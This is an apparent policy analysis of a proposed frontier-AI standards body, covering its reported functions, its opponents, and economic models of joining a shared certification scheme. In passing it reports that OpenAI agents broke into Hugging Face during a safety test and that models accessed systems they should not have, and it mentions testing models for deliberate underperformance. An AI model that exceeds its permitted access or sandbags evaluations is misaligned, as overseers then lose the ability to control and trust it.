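- Elon Musk, who founded xAI, called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions".
- Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "important".
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards.
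- David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI.
- The investor Chamath Palihapitiya found it "well reasoned".
- The actor and investor Ashton Kutcher "agreed".

Kahn also counts Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box as supporters, but does not quote them. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

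These remarks are friendly, but none commits a company to submit a model, pay a fee or accept a verdict. Some of the endorsers seem to want different things. Sacks liked the plan because it would keep the government at a distance, while Clark's company had just asked Congress to let the government block releases. Clark praised the framework, but the sentence about third-party testing would fit Amodei's plan equally well. Because the proposal starts as voluntary and may become compulsory, each supporter can hope for the version they prefer.

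### From a federal plan to a private one

For a few weeks, the government seemed likely to adopt the idea. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration was considering a self-regulatory body for AI under the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop the proposal, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The SEC regulates financial markets, but Kahn explains that it is also the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

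The federal plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. According to 李, who cites The Information's sources, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. If that is accurate, the administration asked the companies to act first, so they did not simply escape federal supervision.

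Public pressure was also growing. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. In September, researchers who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned publicly that AI could kill people on a vast scale. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

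The next day, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been talking about a joint body before Amodei's appeal. OpenAI then confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, states that Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, confirmed the talks.

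This confirmation is the firmest evidence that the plan exists, but it does not cover the later details. The name SAFA, the launch date and the list of functions come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, and from other outlets' summaries of it. The article's sources said the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan notes that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

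### What SAFA would reportedly do

李 and 金融界 list much the same functions, all from The Information's unnamed sources. SAFA would:

- support third-party safety tests before a developer deploys a model
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and developers
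- set the benchmarks that decide which models need an assessment

Turning promises into practices may be the most useful of these, because it could settle some of the differences between the three companies' frameworks. If SAFA set auditors' qualifications, it would resemble an accreditation body and would have influence over which outsiders could examine its own founders.

The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. Stan writes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers SAFA would have. None of the reports describes a power to block a release.

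SAFA would therefore keep the benchmarks, outside testing and industry leadership from Hassabis's plan but drop the federal oversight it depended on. Without that oversight, there is no obvious route from voluntary reviews to a legal requirement. Comparisons with FINRA are misleading because SAFA would answer to nobody outside the industry. None of the reports specify whether SAFA would keep the independent-majority board that Hassabis described in July.

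### What the founders had not decided

The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should test models for safety and dangerous capabilities itself. If it did, it would write the criteria, examine the models and approve the auditors, much as AIUC does with its certificate for AI agents. Otherwise it would depend on other organisations, few of which can currently do the work.

**How to share the work with CAISI.** Some members of the working group reportedly doubted that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had enough resources for increasingly complicated tests, and some wanted to add tests beyond CAISI's. Kahn reported in July that the centre's director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months, and that the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic.

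CAISI could sensibly take the questions that need classified knowledge, such as whether a model's advice would really help build a weapon, and leave the rest to SAFA. But they would compete for the same short period before a release. If they worked one after the other within 30 days, each would have about two weeks.

The Information's sources did not expect Meta or many open-weight developers to be in the first round of assessments. Those developers could come under SAFA's standards later if their models reached the threshold. SAFA had not decided how companies would become members, so it was unclear whether a developer would get a vote before the rules applied to it.

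Postponing coverage of open-weight models would leave a significant gap. If a tester finds a fault in a model that runs only on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI can add a filter or withdraw the model, but once people have downloaded a model's parameters, its developer cannot take them back. A review before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, which Hassabis's plan covered along with closed ones.

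金融界 reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive of the planned body. Krishnan was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and then a senior White House adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. 李 lists others the working group had discussed for leading posts: Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg.

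The possible scientific advisers on the list were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well but have ties that SAFA would have to manage. METR, for example, tests the founding companies' models and might later need SAFA's approval as an auditor. Some people on the list had not been contacted, and the sources did not know whether everyone on it was still under consideration.

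### After the September report

Less than a week later, the White House announced an agreement with a larger group of companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, and submit to independent assessments. A committee of independent board members at each company would review reports on these controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

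The agreement could help SAFA or make it seem less necessary. Six companies have now promised independent assessments without a common standard for the assessors, and SAFA's reported functions include writing one. But Meta, Nvidia and xAI can now say that they have made a public safety commitment without joining an organization. Microsoft, whose chief executive praised Hassabis's plan in July, is not among the three companies behind SAFA or the six signatories.

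As of early December 2026, SAFA does not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members. The reported schedule runs into early 2027, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence that the companies have abandoned the plan. But the name, functions and candidates all come from reports in late September and may have changed since.

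## Who opposed the joint body, and how strong are their objections?

In August and September 2026, the heads of three technology companies reportedly told President Trump that they disliked the federal version of Hassabis's standards body: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which has a large AI business. They opposed a regulator that would review models before release with government backing. The accounts describe objections to the body's power and membership, and do not show any of the three refusing a common test or defending his own company's framework.

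### How the draft order stalled

The White House had put considerable work into the plan. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) describes senior officials meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cited two people who had seen a draft order and reported that the administration had circulated it. The draft called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. By then, officials had described the plan to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), a Chinese news report.

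The Next Web's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) gives two differing accounts, both from unnamed people, of a phone call between Trump and Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. The other person said that Trump had placed the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change his position but wanted any appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment.

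Both versions could be true, since someone who dislikes a plan may still ask for friendly appointees in case it goes ahead. But in the second, Zuckerberg was trying to shape the regulator rather than stop it. This distinction is easy to lose in retelling. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg stopped short of asking for a complete reversal, but a photo caption on the same page describes him as urging Trump to "ditch" the agency.

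The Next Web credits the story to two Politico reporters, while 凤凰网 and The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) credit Business Insider. The dates, sources and details match so closely that both credits probably refer to the same reporting, so the second is not independent confirmation.

The Wall Street Journal then reported on 17 September that Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang had all raised concerns with Trump. Summaries of the article differ on how they did so and how much they achieved. *젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득해 AI규제기구 무산* (권, 2026), a Korean report, says they blocked the body. Another Korean report, *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), says they met Trump separately over several weeks, after which the plan went no further. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) describes phone calls in the previous week. 李's summary of a later article in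 The Information names only Zuckerberg and Huang, and refers to their public opposition.

The calls in September cannot have stalled the order, because The Information had described it as stalled in late August, but they may have ended any chance of reviving it. Trump was also hearing from advisers who disagreed. 정 reports that Wiles and Bessent wanted more oversight, while Sacks wanted as little as possible. 정 also reports that Trump himself had said that slowing AI development could help China and that existing powers were enough, so the executives may have confirmed a view he already held.

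### Musk in July and in September

In July, Musk had called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful". Two months later, he was reportedly among those who talked the president out of it.

The two positions do not flatly contradict each other. In July, Musk praised an essay whose plan began with voluntary reviews, and the White House later turned the idea into a draft order. By 21 August he may have preferred something lighter. 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* reports that Sacks proposed a voluntary ratings body for AI on a podcast that day and said Musk supported it, although Musk did not respond to a request for comment. Even so, Musk's praise in July was a poor guide to what he would reportedly do once the government took up the idea.

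The September report warrants some caution because Musk denied a similar one in May. Semafor had reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to pause the first executive order on frontier models, while OpenAI supported the order. According to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, Musk responded to similar reporting by the Washington Post with "This is false" and added that he still did not know what was in the order. Trump signed a nearly identical order less than two weeks later, so a private appeal to the president can delay a policy without ending it.

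### What the opponents signed instead

Twelve days after the Wall Street Journal's report, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the "morally binding" commitment at the White House, promising among other things to submit to independent assessments. Zuckerberg drafted it and Huang helped win support for it among the AI developers, according to a Politico report cited in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Earlier that month, Huang had said he wanted no new AI laws.

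The leading opponents of a regulator were therefore willing to commit in writing to outside assessment, at least when the commitment specified no common standard or penalty. This suggests that they might accept a voluntary certificate. Their objections would probably return if a government or a group of rivals decided what the certificate required.

The three may also have a financial motive, though none has given it as a reason. Duprey points out that their companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, which slower releases would put at risk. Meta alone expects capital spending of $130–145 billion in 2026. But heavy spending doesn't by itself explain their opposition, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also spend heavily and wanted a shared body. The motive fits Nvidia even less well. Huang told investors in August that the company could supply only about 70% of what customers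 wanted, so a month's wait for a handful of models would hardly have left it with unsold chips.

Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) describes the biggest AI companies as wanting either less regulation or a chance to shape the rules, which could explain both sides' positions. A company with a good chance of shaping the rules has less to fear from a regulator, and Hassabis had spent months briefing officials on his design.

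According to the reports, opponents mainly argue that reviews would cause delay and that the body would give three companies too much power. Cost and secrecy are less prominent in the reports, but the designers of any shared scheme would have to deal with them too.

### Would a month's delay help China?

Zuckerberg argued in an August essay that a policy that delayed a new model by even one month would significantly increase the risk of the United States losing its lead to China. The Next Web replied that no public analysis weighs the harms of a one-month delay against its benefits.

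Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and every American release starts to wait a month for review. The lead in products that people can use falls to five months and stays there, because each later release is delayed by the same month. The lead keeps shrinking only if developers stop work on the next model while they wait, in which case three releases would shorten it by three months.

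Under Hassabis's plan, a developer could continue its research, use the finished model in-house and run its own tests during the review. If it already spent three weeks testing a finished model, a simultaneous 30-day review would delay release by only nine days. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger against a pause in training, such as the six-week pause Anthropic chose in November, because that delays the next model itself.

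A month's delay still hurts the developer, which earns nothing from the model during that time, and customers such as hospitals and software companies, which have to wait for a better tool. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often a review would catch something serious, which nobody has measured. The Next Web cites recent disclosures by two leading American developers that their models had accessed systems they should not have. Those disclosures strengthen the case for oversight, but a review just before release would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, before such a review would have taken place.

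### A queue for AI models

Sacks called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, and imagined models waiting in line to be tested.

That could happen if the body were too small. Suppose one team examines one model at a time, each review takes 30 days, and developers submit ten models a year at random times. The team would be busy 82% of the time, and because submissions would sometimes bunch together, the average model would wait nearly ten weeks for its review to begin. A second team would cut the average wait to about three days. Sacks's objection is therefore a good argument for generous funding, or for a rule that lets a developer release its model if the reviewers miss their deadline, but a weaker one against having a reviewer at all.

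FINRA's experience would not help much in predicting the queue for approval. According to Politico, as cited by The Next Web, FINRA has little involvement in approving new investment products, whereas approval before release was meant to be the AI body's main job.

Sacks would rather copy the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which runs the voluntary American film ratings. He says the association prevented more intrusive government action by promoting standards. A ratings scheme would be quick and cheap, and it would suit some risks, such as a chatbot giving children unsuitable answers. But a film rating works by helping people decide what to watch. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, a warning label won't protect the victims, because most of them will never have chosen to use the model.

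Sacks's deeper worry, in May, was that voluntary vetting would become compulsory. Fortune (2026) reports that he told Trump it could act as a de facto licensing regime, and that a later administration might easily make it mandatory. He was right about Hassabis's plan, since Hassabis openly wanted the tests to become compulsory once they had been shown to work, but the two men disagree about whether that would be good.

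### Cost as a barrier

In Duprey's summary, the three executives fear that the body would create a "regulatory moat" around OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fixed costs could help create one because they take a larger share of a small company's budget.

Suppose a review costs a developer $5 million in staff time, computing and legal advice. That is a tenth of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million a year, but less than 0.004% of Meta's capital spending for the year. Cost is therefore a serious objection for small developers, but not for the companies whose leaders reportedly went to Trump.

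Hassabis's answer was to exempt weaker models, which would protect most small developers at first. That protection would weaken as better training methods make a given level of ability cheaper to reach, because a small company may one day build a model that crosses a fixed danger threshold. The scheme could then exempt the company and miss a dangerous model, or review the model and impose the cost. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would ease the choice, because the small company would get the same tests for less money.

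### Rules written by the leaders

Concentration of power is the objection that 권 and 정 both report, and none of the plans published so far fully answers it.

 

A standard can exclude competitors without naming them. If it required the protections that Anthropic puts on its CB-1 models, no open-weight developer could comply, because users can remove filters from models they run themselves, and weights that anyone may download can't be protected from theft. Although the requirements would look like good safety practice, they would effectively ban the open release of such models.

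A fairer standard would specify a result, such as whether an attacker who spends a week trying to remove a model's safeguards can then get meaningful help with a weapon. The same test would apply to open and closed models. Open models would probably fail more often, but because of a danger that the testers had demonstrated.

The board's membership matters as well as the wording. Hassabis wanted an independent majority, which would have limited the three leaders' control as long as the companies did not choose it. Zuckerberg reportedly asked for appointees who shared Trump's approach. That would also have limited the leaders' control, but by giving the White House more influence over the tests. A later president could have used that influence to make the tests much stricter.

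The collapse of the federal plan may have left the opponents with less say than before. SAFA would reportedly be founded by the same three companies, without government supervision. 李 writes that some in the industry fear it could become a barrier to entry and shut open-weight developers out of writing the standards. Meta can at least ignore SAFA's verdicts for now, which it might not have been able to do with a federal body's.

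李 also reports a different kind of doubt, from someone who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work. This person thought that a new organisation would not necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes set one up in response to public worry. The doubt is reasonable, because SAFA's founders already belong to the Forum. They could answer it by having SAFA do something the Forum does not, such as refusing to approve an auditor that a founder had chosen.

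### Models that nobody can recall

On 24 July, ten days after Hassabis published his essay, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging American policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open-weight models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Microsoft's chief executive also called Hassabis's plan "important" that month. The two positions are compatible, since a company can oppose broad restrictions on open models and still want testers to examine the few that might be dangerous.

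Judging by their businesses, the signatories also have commercial reasons to support open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, so more freely available models mean more customers for both.

The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. This affects Zuckerberg's argument about delay, because a mistaken release is permanent, whereas a month's wait is temporary.

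Open models are easier to certify in one respect. Testers can run them on their own computers, without sending secret questions to the developer, and can keep testing for years without anyone's permission. A certificate for an open model should probably describe what the model can do with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. Most open models could easily pass on that basis, and publicizing this might help their developers win over cautious customers.

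### Showing a rival an unreleased model

A developer that submits a model for review reveals that the model exists, roughly when it will launch and what it does well. Competitors would like to know all three, because the industry's leaders are seldom more than a few months apart. If reviewers kept large numbers of the model's answers, a rival that obtained them could also use them to train its own model.

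Reviewers can do much of their work without access to the trained parameters, the most valuable secret, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5.2. Harder questions require more access. A reviewer checking whether a model deliberately underperforms may need to read its hidden reasoning, and one measuring dangerous knowledge may need a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

The risk depends heavily on who employs the reviewers. Staff on loan from one developer should not examine another's unreleased model, because even honest reviewers cannot forget what they learned when they return. A body with its own permanent staff could make them wait before taking a job with a developer, record who had seen which model, and withhold detailed results from members until launch day. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let government testers examine their models before release, but they may be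 less willing to give the same access to an organisation in which their closest competitors have a vote.

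## When does a developer gain by joining a shared scheme?

A developer's gain from joining depends largely on how many of its competitors join too. A customer such as a hospital can stop sending out its own questionnaires if every large developer holds a certificate, but if only one does, the customer has nothing to compare that certificate with. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) illustrates this effect with the telephone, which is worth more to its owner as more households get one. Many of the drawbacks of joining, such as the staff time it takes and the loss of control over borderline cases, stay the same however many others join.

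### A game with four developers

Suppose four developers decide separately whether to join a scheme, and each one that joins loses 3 but gains 2 from every other member. Each member of a group of k then has a net gain of 2(k − 1) − 3, while a developer that stays out gains 0.

| Members in the group | Each member earns |
|---|---|
| 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that no developer can do better by changing its decision alone. If nobody has joined, the first to join would lose 3, so nobody does. If all four have joined, any developer that left would earn 0 instead of 3, so everybody stays. Groups of two or three are not stable. Members of a group of two lose money, so they leave, and the fourth developer joins a group of three because it can earn 3 by doing so.

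All four developers would prefer full membership, but membership could stay at zero for years even if none of them objects to the scheme. If a developer thinks each of the other three will join with probability p, it expects to earn 6p − 3 from joining, which is positive only when p is above one half. A joint launch avoids this problem because three companies that sign on the same day each know they will have two partners and earn at least 1.

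If one developer's cost rises from 3 to 7, perhaps because it would have to change how it releases its models, it stays out, since it would earn 6 − 7 = −1 even if everyone else joined. The other three earn 1 each and have no reason to leave. But if one of them leaves anyway, the remaining two earn −1 each and leave as well. When all four had the same costs, the group could lose a member and the other three would still gain from staying.

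The three members could afford to pay the reluctant developer to join. Its membership would raise each member's earnings from 1 to 3, a total gain of 6, and a payment of a little more than 1 would make joining worthwhile for the developer. If each member paid 0.5, the developer would earn 0.5 and each member would earn 2.5. But *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) explains that standards bodies do not encourage such payments, partly because competitors who pay one another to agree may run into antitrust trouble. A discount on fees might be easier to defend.

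Models of the AI race can also have two stable outcomes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can hold back and let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest model for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A scheme that told developers roughly what their rivals had built could therefore help them hold back, although developers are reluctant to share that information.

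Joining a certification scheme would not necessarily slow developers down. In an illustrative scenario from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research spending would extend this to 69 months, while restraint by one lab alone would add much less time. Gan concludes that September's White House agreement would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not reduce what each lab gains from speed. A certification scheme that set no limit on speed would not slow the race either.

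### When outsiders share the benefit

Developers outside the scheme may also benefit from it, although the analysis so far has assumed they earn nothing. If certified models rarely cause serious harm, the public may come to trust AI in general, which will help even a developer that never paid for a test. Economists call this free riding. The same problem arises with accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, so each developer has an incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the cost.

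Suppose an outsider earns s for every member of the group. If all four developers are members and their costs are back at 3, each earns 3, and one that left would earn 3s. Full membership is therefore stable only if s is no more than 1, half of what a member gains from each fellow member. If s is 1.5, a developer that leaves earns 4.5. Each of the remaining three then earns 1 but could earn 3 by leaving, so they leave too, and eventually everyone earns 0.

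The group of three that formed when the fourth developer's cost was 7 is even more fragile. Its members earn 1 and a leaver would get 2s, so a member would gain by leaving whenever s is above 0.5 and the other two stay. It might still stay if it expected the other two to quit soon after it left, since there would then be no benefit left to share. This fear of collapse can hold a small group together, but only if its members believe that the others would leave.

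A scheme can reduce free riding by making it obvious who is certified. It can also offer a benefit that does not depend on how many developers join. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for researchers, points out that a lab adopting the code alone would take on a burden its competitors avoided, but that purchasing rules could turn compliance into an advantage. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that audits help with procurement and increase investors' confidence. In the game, if certified developers each gained an extra 4 from such customers and investors, the first to join would earn 1 instead of losing 3, and "nobody joins" would no longer be stable.

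Free riding also affects who writes the rules. Everyone can use a finished standard, but only some companies pay to send engineers to the meetings. Farrell and Simcoe note that this can leave committees with too many firms that have a stake in a particular outcome.

### Agreeing on whose rules to use

Developers that all want a common scheme may still disagree about whose thresholds it should use. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes this conflict using two companies that each prefer their own technology. Each earns B if they use different technologies and a larger amount, C, if they use the same one. The company whose technology becomes the standard earns an extra D. The larger D is, the harder each company will push for its own technology. For an AI developer, D might include not having to rewrite its framework or rerun years of tests.

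*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for firms to settle on a common technology. In a committee, the firms negotiate before either commits. In a market, one firm commits and hopes the other will follow, which fails if both commit to different technologies at once. The committee reaches agreement more often but takes longer, and on balance it does better than the market. A hybrid, in which firms keep negotiating but either may go ahead alone, does better than the committee.

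SAFA would be a committee, but its founders could try the hybrid by letting any member publish a proposed threshold and start using it while talks continued. This would be less risky for developers than for the firms in the model, which cannot reverse their choices. Developers already revise their frameworks often, so one that adopted the wrong threshold could probably switch.

In Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 model, two companies each have a proposal, and each knows the quality of its own but not of its rival's. They argue until one gives in, and they can't pay each other or compromise. The winner then earns W times the quality of the chosen proposal, and the loser earns L times that quality, where W is larger than L. The company with the better proposal has more to gain from holding out, so the better proposal wins. But holding out causes delay, which grows with the companies' vested interest,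 v = (W − L)/L.

Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A company with a proposal of quality q then holds out for (v/r) × ln(1/(1 − q²)) years, where v is the fraction by which winning pays more than losing and r is the annual rate at which the companies discount future earnings. At a discount rate of 20%, a company with a proposal of quality 0.5 holds out for nearly nine months if winning pays 50% more than losing, and about 17 months if it pays twice as much. FrontierMath Tier 4 passed through its most useful range in about seven months, so a test could easily be obsolete by the time a committee agreed on it. Real committees have been even slower than these estimates. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, reported an average of 87 months in 1991.

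A neutral member with a casting vote can shorten the argument between two sides, even without knowing whose proposal is better. The member lets them argue for a while, then picks a proposal at random. By then the sponsors of poor proposals have mostly given in, so a random choice does little harm. The independent directors in Hassabis's plan could do this job.

It would also help if developers had less to gain from getting their own standard adopted. *Position* (2026), which argues for common technical protocols in AI governance, recommends standards that specify what a developer must demonstrate but leave the method open. A company would lose less if a rival's standard of that kind were adopted.

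In the model, the better proposal wins because the companies differ only in the quality of their proposals. In reality, some companies can wait longer than others. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often more eager to have a standard, which may favour large firms' proposals. For example, a start-up that needs a certificate to win its first hospital contract cannot hold out as long as Google can.

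### Choosing a certifier

Where several certifiers compete, a developer also has to decide how strict a certifier it wants. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses that choice. In the model, a customer's benefit from a product is a + b + c, where a is the product's apparent strength, which everyone knows; b is its hidden quality, which only the certifier can discover; and c is concessions to the customer, which cost the seller money. A strict certifier approves fewer products, but its approval persuades more customers.

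Suppose b is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and customers buy if they expect a total benefit, a + b, of at least 0. A fairly well-regarded developer has an a of −2 and offers no concessions. If a lenient certifier approves every product with a b above −8, approved products have an average b of 1. Customers then expect a total of −2 + 1 = −1 and refuse to buy. If the certifier instead requires a b above −6, the average rises to 2 and the expected total to 0, which is just enough for customers to buy. The developer has an 80% chance of passing.

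A less trusted developer, with a = −5, needs a certifier that sets the bar at 0, and has a 50% chance of passing. It could raise that chance back to 80% by offering a concession worth 3, such as a promise to pay for certain damage. In general, sellers with attractive products can choose friendlier certifiers and concede less.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) tested the theory on nearly 60 bodies, mostly in computing and telecommunications. As predicted, bodies that favoured the companies proposing standards demanded fewer concessions from those companies. The pattern was weaker where few bodies competed. The concessions measured were mostly about patent licences, so the study provides little direct evidence about AI safety.

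The model also assumes that customers bear the consequences of poor quality. That is reasonable when a chatbot gives a company's staff wrong answers. But many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, so companies may invest too little in preventing them. Customers may also be happy with a lenient certificate for dangerous capabilities, as long as it satisfies their insurers.

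### Predictions for five kinds of company

The predictions below about how different companies would respond to a shared scheme are inferences from these models. Because companies had already taken some positions in 2026, only their later behaviour can test the predictions.

**A leader with a mature framework** is likely to support a scheme built on its own thresholds and resist one that departs from them. Farrell and Klemperer, reviewing research on markets where customers find it costly to switch, conclude that incompatible products are often more profitable, especially for dominant firms, which gives leaders a reason to avoid common standards. An AI leader may gain less from avoiding them, because customers can buy its model whether or not its safety tests match anyone else's. The prediction would be wrong if a leader accepted thresholds very different from its own when no law or large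 customer required it to.

A **fast follower**, a developer a few months behind the leaders with a less detailed framework, should wait until at least two leaders have joined. Customers trust it less than the leaders, so it has more to gain from a certificate, but it also has more to lose from delay. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. A follower should therefore ask for short reviews and a long transition period. This prediction would be wrong if a follower joined before any leader, or stayed out after customers began to demand certificates.

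For **an open-weight developer**, the details of the rules should matter most. If the scheme requires filters that users can remove, or the power to recall a model, this developer resembles the one with a joining cost of 7. If the scheme instead tests what a model can do without safeguards, the developer should join, at least for models likely to pass. If it refused even then, it probably objects to outside testing itself. If it willingly joined a scheme that required filters or the power to recall, the models of the joining decision would have overstated its costs.

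**A Chinese developer** will probably agree to have its released models tested if foreign customers ask for a certificate and its American competitors do not control the certifier. It will probably refuse to give unreleased models to a body in which those competitors vote. Chinese officials may also discourage membership, since the *International AI Safety Report* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt measures that slow development if they think others are not doing the same. If the developer's models are open-weight, a certifier can test them without the developer's cooperation, so the developer may get some of the benefit without joining. This prediction would be wrong if the developer became a full member of an American-led body early on, or if it refused a neutral certifier that important customers had asked for.

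**A company that sells evaluations** gains from almost any scheme that increases demand for testing. It should therefore favour broad membership and frequent retesting, and oppose a single free test or strict limits on its other work for developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when developers pay them or buy other services from them. It also reports that some evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, including rules on pay and on when to withdraw from a case, which counts somewhat against the prediction. Stronger evidence against it would be an evaluation company that gave its main test to a shared scheme for free, or backed a rule that made it lose its largest client.

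## What happened when other industries replaced company tests with shared ones?

Computer makers, card companies and timber firms faced a similar choice before AI developers did. Computer and database vendors formed a council in 1988 to govern their speed tests, and it still operates. Visa and MasterCard merged their security rules in 2004 and made shops follow them. In forestry, environmental groups and the timber industry backed separate certificates, which still compete.

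### Database benchmarks

In the early 1980s, businesses began letting clerks and customers update central records directly, for instance through cash machines. Vendors competed hard to sell the computers that handled these transactions. From the mid-1980s they advertised speeds measured with TP1, a test from IBM, but journalists and buyers put little trust in the figures. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) explains that TP1 inflated results by leaving out the network and the pauses while users think, and that nobody supervised the tests.

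A better test did not stop vendors from inflating their scores. In April 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published DebitCredit, a test that simulated a bank's whole system. It required 95% of transactions to finish within a second, and vendors had to publish the system's full cost, including five years of maintenance. Vendors adopted the name but often dropped the requirements that lowered their scores. By then, many vendors felt that their competitors' claims were ruining everyone's credibility.

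On 10 August 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). The council published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. TPC-A resembled DebitCredit but had a looser time limit, and each vendor had to release its test data in a Full Disclosure Report. The first results appeared in July 1990, nearly two years after the council formed.

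The best TPC-A score rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692. Shanley, who was the council's administrator, attributes only part of the rise to better products. The first result came from a poorly tuned system, and vendors learned from one another how to run the test. Some of the rise in AI benchmark scores probably has similar causes.

At first the council relied on rivals to catch cheating. Rivals began complaining as soon as the first results came out, so in 1990 and 1991 the council set up a procedure for challenging results. A technical board investigates, the members vote, and the council removes any result that seriously breaks the rules. The council can also fine members that misuse results in their advertising.

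A gap in this procedure became obvious in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software purely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied, with some justification, that it had followed the written rules. The council never decided whether Oracle had done anything wrong, but it banned features that have no real-world use and "whose primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results". Oracle withdrew all its results by October 1994 and did not test the option against the new rule.

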